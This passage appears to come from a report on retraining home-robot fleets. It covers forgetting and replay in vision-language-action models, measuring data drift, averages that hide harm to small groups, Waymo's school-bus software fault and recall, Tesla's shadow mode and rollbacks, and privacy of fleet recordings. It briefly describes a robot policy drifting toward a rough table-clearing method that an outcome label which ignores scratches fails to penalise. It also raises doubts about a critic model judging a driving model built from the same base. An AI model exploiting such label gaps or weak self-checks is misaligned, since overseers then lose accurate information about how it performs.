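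A standard measure of forgetting is backward transfer. If *c*ⱼ,ₖ is the score on task *j* after training on task *k*, backward transfer after *k* tasks is

[1/(*k* − 1)] · Σ (*c*ⱼ,ₖ − *c*ⱼ,ⱼ),

summed over the earlier tasks. For the one-armed tasks it was −81.0 without replay, meaning that the policy had lost 81 points per earlier task, and +1.5 with replay. How often the policy practised old tasks mattered a lot. When they supplied only 5% of the batches, backward transfer was −21.1. At 50% it reached +8.7, but the policy then had trouble learning new tasks.

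*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found in simulation that VLAs resist forgetting only when they can practise on some old data, which is called replay. On one group of LIBERO tasks, π0 lost about 70 percentage points of success on earlier tasks without replay and nothing with it. VLAs need less replay than smaller models trained from scratch. With 2% of the old data, they lost 10 to 20 points on average, while the smaller models lost 40 to 50. A few steps of further training also restored skills that seemed lost, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still in the model. *Information-Theoretic Constraints for Continual Vision-Language-Action Alignment* (2026) likewise traces forgetting to weakened links between what the model sees, the instruction and the action.

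If 25 demonstrations can preserve a skill, a robot maker could record them in its own test rooms with consenting participants, and it would have less reason to store customers' videos indefinitely. Preserving the skill across thousands of different kitchens would take more demonstrations, and nobody has shown how many.

The same replay settings may not suit every skill. When Zhu and colleagues alternated between one-armed and two-armed tasks, settings that had worked before failed to preserve the policy's two-armed skills, because practice with one arm was teaching it to keep the other arm still. They had to increase replay to 30% of batches and draw two-armed examples twice as often. A fleet of home robots that spent the summer mostly vacuuming could similarly lose its ability to fold sheets.

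### Telling the changes apart

A maker can start by measuring how much the data have changed. For the mix of tasks, it can compare each task's share of requests in two months, *aₖ* and *bₖ*:

½ Σ |*aₖ* − *bₖ*|.

If dishes go from 40% to 45% of requests, floors from 30% to 45% and laundry from 30% to 10%, the result is 20%, meaning that a fifth of the requests would have to be for a different task for the months to match. For quantities such as brightness or the number of objects on the floor, the distance Perdomo and colleagues use works better because it also measures how far the values have moved. A maker could also track how often operators take over and how often the robot uses each method, which would have shown that the rough method was becoming more common.

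These numbers show that something changed, but not why. To find the cause, the maker needs to hold something constant. One option is to keep a set of test homes with the same furniture, objects and list of requests every time, and never train on recordings from them. If a new version of the policy does worse there than the old one did, the policy is the most likely cause, provided the robots are in good condition. The other option is to keep an old version running in a few randomly chosen customers' homes.

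Suppose that last winter's policy succeeded in 90% of tasks in the test homes and 88% in customers' homes. In summer, the maker tries both versions in both places:

| | Fixed test homes | Customers' homes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winter policy, tested in summer | 90% | 80% |
| Summer policy | 92% | 87% |

If changes in customers' homes, or in the robots there, lowered the old policy's success rate from 88% to 80% and retraining raised it to 87%, a report of average success would show only a one-point drop. A maker that saw only that average might stop retraining just when it was most useful.

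This comparison still doesn't show whether customers' homes changed on their own or because people had adapted to earlier versions of the robot. To find out, the maker would have to keep some randomly chosen homes on the old policy for several rounds of retraining and see whether they changed differently from the rest. Those households would get worse service in the meantime, so the maker should ask them first and probably pay them.

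After a few years, the bottles and appliances in fixed test homes will also stop resembling what customers own. If staff choose every release by its score in those homes, they may end up with a policy that suits the test homes better than customers' homes. The maker can add new test homes and keep the old ones for a time, so that it can compare results from before and after the change.

Separate results for each group of homes are needed to find losses that the average conceals. Suppose that retraining helps most homes but harms a small group with unusual layouts, and that some of that group then leave:

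| | Share of tasks before | Success before | Share of tasks after | Success after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most homes | 95% | 90% | 98% | 92% |
| Unusual layouts | 5% | 85% | 2% | 60% |
| Whole fleet | 100% | 89.8% | 100% | 91.4% |

The fleet's average rises even though the robot now fails at two tasks in five in the smaller group. Part of the rise comes from that group's departure. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) describes the same effect in the model of Hashimoto and colleagues, where overall accuracy can improve because a badly served minority counts for less as it shrinks. An average can also be misleading for a single policy. When Zhu and colleagues trained one policy on all five tasks, the average score of 82.6 was only about four points below that of the separate policies, but the score for pressing a button fell from 100 to 33.3.

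Large losses in a small group are fairly easy to confirm. About 50 trials of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 85% to 60%, whereas detecting a fall of two percentage points would take thousands. It is harder to know which groups to check. Asking customers about disability or religion would create a sensitive record, but a maker can group homes by floor plan, task, the age of the robot or the month in which the customer joined. It should also keep counting customers who have left, for example by reporting how many of the homes that joined in January still get good results in June. Otherwise the statistics will leave out the people who had the worst experiences.

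Neither method would detect the rough way of clearing a table as long as the outcome label ignored scratches. But staff in a test home can check for scratches by photographing the tabletop before and after the robot clears it a few hundred times.

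## What car fleets show about collecting data and releasing updates

Self-driving car companies have for years collected data from their cars and used it to update the software, and makers of home robots are building a similar loop. Police, school districts and regulators see some of the cars' mistakes because the cars drive in public. One of the best-documented cases of an update going wrong involves Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and school buses in Austin, Texas.

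### Waymo and the school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", including buses. On August 20, 2025, it released software that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way, and it had deployed the software widely by mid-September. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road.

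This explanation comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo later filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. A change to one part of the system caused an older feature to misfire. Waymo does not mention retraining in the report, so the case is evidence about software updates in general.

On September 22, Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of the fault, and a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus near children who were getting off. A media report about the Atlanta incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on October 17, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix in stages from November 5 to 17, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. By then Waymo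 knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, but no collisions.

Waymo told Austin's school district on November 5 that the fix was in place, but on November 20 the district complained of five more violations since then. The district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of the cars involved may not have had the fix yet, because the rollout took until November 17. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused. On November 24 the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it planned to pause or file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

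Waymo filed the recall on December 10 for 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so the recall recorded the fix but didn't change how any car drove. Early that month, the district had lent the company seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Two or three more violations followed.

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin did stop for a bus, then sent a question to a remote employee in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus. Correcting the prediction fault could not have prevented this incident, because the wrong answer came from a person. Remote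 operators of home robots can make similar mistakes, and the policy may copy them.

NHTSA closed its first investigation on November 6, 2026 and opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the fix was adequate. It said most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The total number of incidents is confidential, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB has announced a conclusion.

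The fix may have helped even though most incidents came after it. The faulty version was in wide use for about two months, while the period since then includes about nine months of school. If there had been 20 incidents before the fix and 30 after it, 60% would have come afterwards, even though the monthly rate had fallen by two-thirds. Austin's count also suggests a slower pace. The school district had recorded 19 violations by November 20 and 24 by mid-January, though the weeks between included the winter holidays. The district's cameras now catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. Waymo said in December that its cars did better than human drivers around school buses, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing how often the cars meet a school bus.

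### How Waymo trains and tests its software

Waymo describes its training loop in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A program called the Critic searches the records of driverless trips for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives to what the car did, trains the driving model on them and tests the new model in a simulator, where the Critic checks whether the problem is gone. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company says it also finds events through feedback from riders and communities, and that software labels the recordings automatically.

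The home-robot systems described earlier instead learn mainly from actions that a robot or operator took. If a robot drops a plate, its maker could similarly generate a better grip and train on that, but would need a good simulator to know whether the grip would have held.

Waymo builds its driving model, simulator and Critic from the same underlying model, so all three could share blind spots, although the company says the Critic keeps the driving model from "grading its own homework". Philip Koopman, a researcher on self-driving safety, raised a related objection to AI-generated test worlds in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026): "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Waymo spotted the school bus problem through monitoring soon after the wide release, but its earlier tests had not prevented it.

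An older method is log replay, in which a company feeds recorded sensor data to new software and checks what the software would have done. The recordings contain real glare, rain and odd behaviour, and replaying them puts nobody at risk. But the other cars in a recording cannot react. If the new software brakes earlier than the original car did, the car behind still follows its recorded path and may appear to drive through it. Waymo therefore also uses closed-loop simulation, in which simulated road users respond to what its car does.

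Waymo has also simulated what would have happened if its test drivers had not taken over, to separate takeovers that prevented a crash from those that were merely cautious (Webb, Smith and colleagues, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, 2020). Before starting driverless service in a new area, the company runs the candidate software through a fixed set of dangerous situations and compares some of the results with those from a test track, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022).

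Waymo kept trained people in its cars for a long time. In new places, it started with human drivers, then let its software drive with a trained operator at the wheel, and only later removed the operator. By September 2020 its cars had driven themselves for more than 20 million miles, but only 74,000 of those miles (about 0.4%) had no operator at the wheel.

Waymo explains in *Safe to Deploy* (2025) that safety-relevant updates now have to meet twelve criteria and that senior managers on a Safety Board help oversee release decisions. It does not appear to have published how often it retrains, how many cars receive a new version first or what result would stop a rollout. The school-bus recall report gives no indication that Waymo considered rolling the fleet back to an earlier version, and the company left the faulty version in use until the new one was ready.

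Waymo has been more willing to restrict its cars in other cases. In 2026 it found that they might drive into standing water on faster roads. While it worked on a permanent fix, it tightened the limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. It also restricted freeway driving after cars entered closed construction zones on freeways, according to NHTSA's record of a separate recall. The Austin district had asked for a similar restriction, a temporary limit on when the cars could drive.

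### Shadow mode and rollback at Tesla

Tesla can test new software in shadow mode while people drive their cars. The software receives the same camera images as the working system and makes its own predictions or decisions, but does not control the car. Tesla can then look at cases where the software's decision differed from the driver's, or where it predicted something that did not happen.

At an investor event in April 2019, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described how the company trained a network to predict when a car in the next lane was about to cut in. Tesla collected clips of cars cutting in, which software could label automatically because the end of each clip showed what the other car had done. Tesla trained the network on the clips, ran it in shadow mode, collected its mistakes and trained it again. It repeated this for several rounds before letting the network affect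 how cars drove.

Shadow mode works well for a prediction like this because the camera shows a few seconds later whether the prediction was right. It is less informative about actions. If the software would have braked and the driver did not, either could have been right, and the recording cannot show what would have happened after braking.

Tesla has also released software in stages and rolled it back. In October 2021 it sent version 10.3 of its "Full Self-Driving" beta to a limited group of owners. Some cars soon gave false collision warnings or braked unexpectedly. Within about a day, Elon Musk announced a return to version 10.2. Tesla released a corrected version shortly afterwards and later recalled nearly 12,000 cars. The limited release kept the fault away from most Tesla owners, but it was customers who found it, on public roads.

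Tesla does not seem to publish what causes a car to send a clip for training, how many people label the clips, or what results a new version must achieve before wider release.

### Who sees what cars record

Reuters reported in April 2023 that Tesla employees had shared recordings from customers' cars through an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. The report relied on interviews with nine former employees. The recordings included crashes and a naked man approaching a car. Tesla had told customers the recordings were anonymous, but several of the former employees said their software could show where a recording was made, which might reveal where an owner lived.

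Tesla's current *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* similarly promises that clips from the outside cameras used for "fleet learning" are not linked to a rider's account, although clips of up to 30 seconds from a crash or emergency stop are. Removing the link protects the rider, but an unlinked clip can still show a pedestrian's face or somebody's front door.

Tesla keeps a robotaxi's cabin camera off by default except for purposes such as support, emergencies and checking the car after a ride. But during invitation-only early access, it collects cabin-camera and sound data by default for research and development. Riders outside that programme who choose to share sound data must confirm that the other occupants consent. Tesla therefore leaves the account holder to obtain their agreement, much as iRobot did with its testers.

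In 2025, the researcher Jane Manchun Wong found an unreleased page in Waymo's app that would have let riders opt out of having their personal information, including interior camera data associated with their identity, used to train generative AI. Waymo told Gizmodo that the page was placeholder text and that it had no plans to use the data for targeted advertising (*Waymo Considering Using In-Vehicle Cameras to Sell Ads and Train Its AI*). But it confirmed that it uses such data to train models for purposes including safety and checking that cars are clean.

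People outside a car have fewer choices. The Dutch data-protection authority investigated Tesla's Sentry Mode, which uses a parked car's cameras to guard against theft and damage and had been filming passers-by. In February 2023 the authority announced that Tesla had changed the settings so that owners had to choose to film and the headlights flashed to warn people walking past. It did not fine Tesla, because it considered the cars' owners legally responsible for the recordings. A robot maker that trains on household video would find it harder to pass that responsibility to its customers.

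### Why homes are harder to supervise than roads

In Austin, the evidence came partly from cameras that Waymo did not control. A private room usually has no independent source of evidence. If a robot leaves a gas ring on, the maker may learn of it only from the robot's own recording or from a customer who noticed. More cameras in the kitchen would supply evidence but reduce the privacy of the people who live there.

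Road users also share rules that households don't. A school bus's stop arm means the same thing to every driver, so Waymo could test its cars with seven buses in a car park. A home robot maker can write common rules about knives, hot pans and broken glass, but not about where to put a wet pan, because one family wants it in the cupboard and another wants it left to dry.

Regulators also learn about car crashes through mandatory reports. One of these reports prompted an investigation in January 2026 after a Waymo car hit a child (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Even for cars, mandatory reporting misses incidents without a crash, which is why the school-bus investigation began with a media report. American makers of consumer products must report defects that could create a substantial hazard, but they don't seem to have to report each injury involving a home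 robot.

The person supervising a home robot may not be trained for it. Tau's remote operators resemble Waymo's early test drivers, because supervising the robot is their job. When a NEO works autonomously, its owner is like a Tesla beta tester, but may be asleep at the time. Companies can do some of this testing in employees' homes first, as 1X has been doing.

### Release checks for a fleet of home robots

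| Check | Could a home fleet use it now? | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log replay | Yes | Recorded objects and people cannot respond to a new movement |
| Shadow mode | Yes, while a person operates the robot | Two different movements may both be good |
| Staged release | Yes | A small fleet rarely encounters unusual faults |
| Rollback | Yes | Episodes from the bad version may stay in the training data |
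| Switching off a task | Yes | The customer loses that service for a time |
| Closed-loop simulation | Partly | Cloth, liquids and people are hard to simulate accurately |
| Independent safety check on the robot | Partly | Many household rules are unwritten or differ between homes |
| Outside witnesses and mandatory incident reports | No | Few people outside the household or company can see what happened |

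Tau is well placed to use shadow mode because an operator already watches every visit. A new policy could process the same images and choose its own movements while the operator controlled the robot. Comparing exact hand positions would produce many false alarms, since people pick up a mug in different ways. It would be more useful to compare clear choices, such as which object to pick up or whether to stop when a child comes close.

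A staged release needs enough use to reveal problems. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation. Tau does about 14 cleanings a week, so a fault that appeared in one visit in 200 would take about 14 weeks on average to show up once, even if every visit used the new policy. A company of Tau's size has to rely more on test homes, where staff can set up the situations they are worried about.

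Rollback is easy if the maker keeps the previous version and the robots' hardware still supports it. The maker has to decide in advance what will trigger a rollback, such as any injury or a certain number of broken glasses. Otherwise, staff may keep waiting for a fix while the faulty version stays in use. After a rollback, staff can use each episode's record of origin to find the episodes that robots recorded while running the faulty version and exclude them from the next retraining round.

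Waymo's cars also have a separate system that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. A similar system in a home robot could limit its speed and the rooms it enters, and stop it from carrying a knife near a child. It would not catch a harmful act done gently, such as putting medicine in a low cupboard that a child can reach.

A maker would have to create new ways for outsiders to scrutinize its robots. It could publish injuries, breakages and operator takeovers per 1,000 hours for each version, and let an independent laboratory test new versions in homes the maker had never seen. Customers could report incidents directly to a regulator and choose whether to attach video. These reports would still miss anything that nobody in the home noticed.
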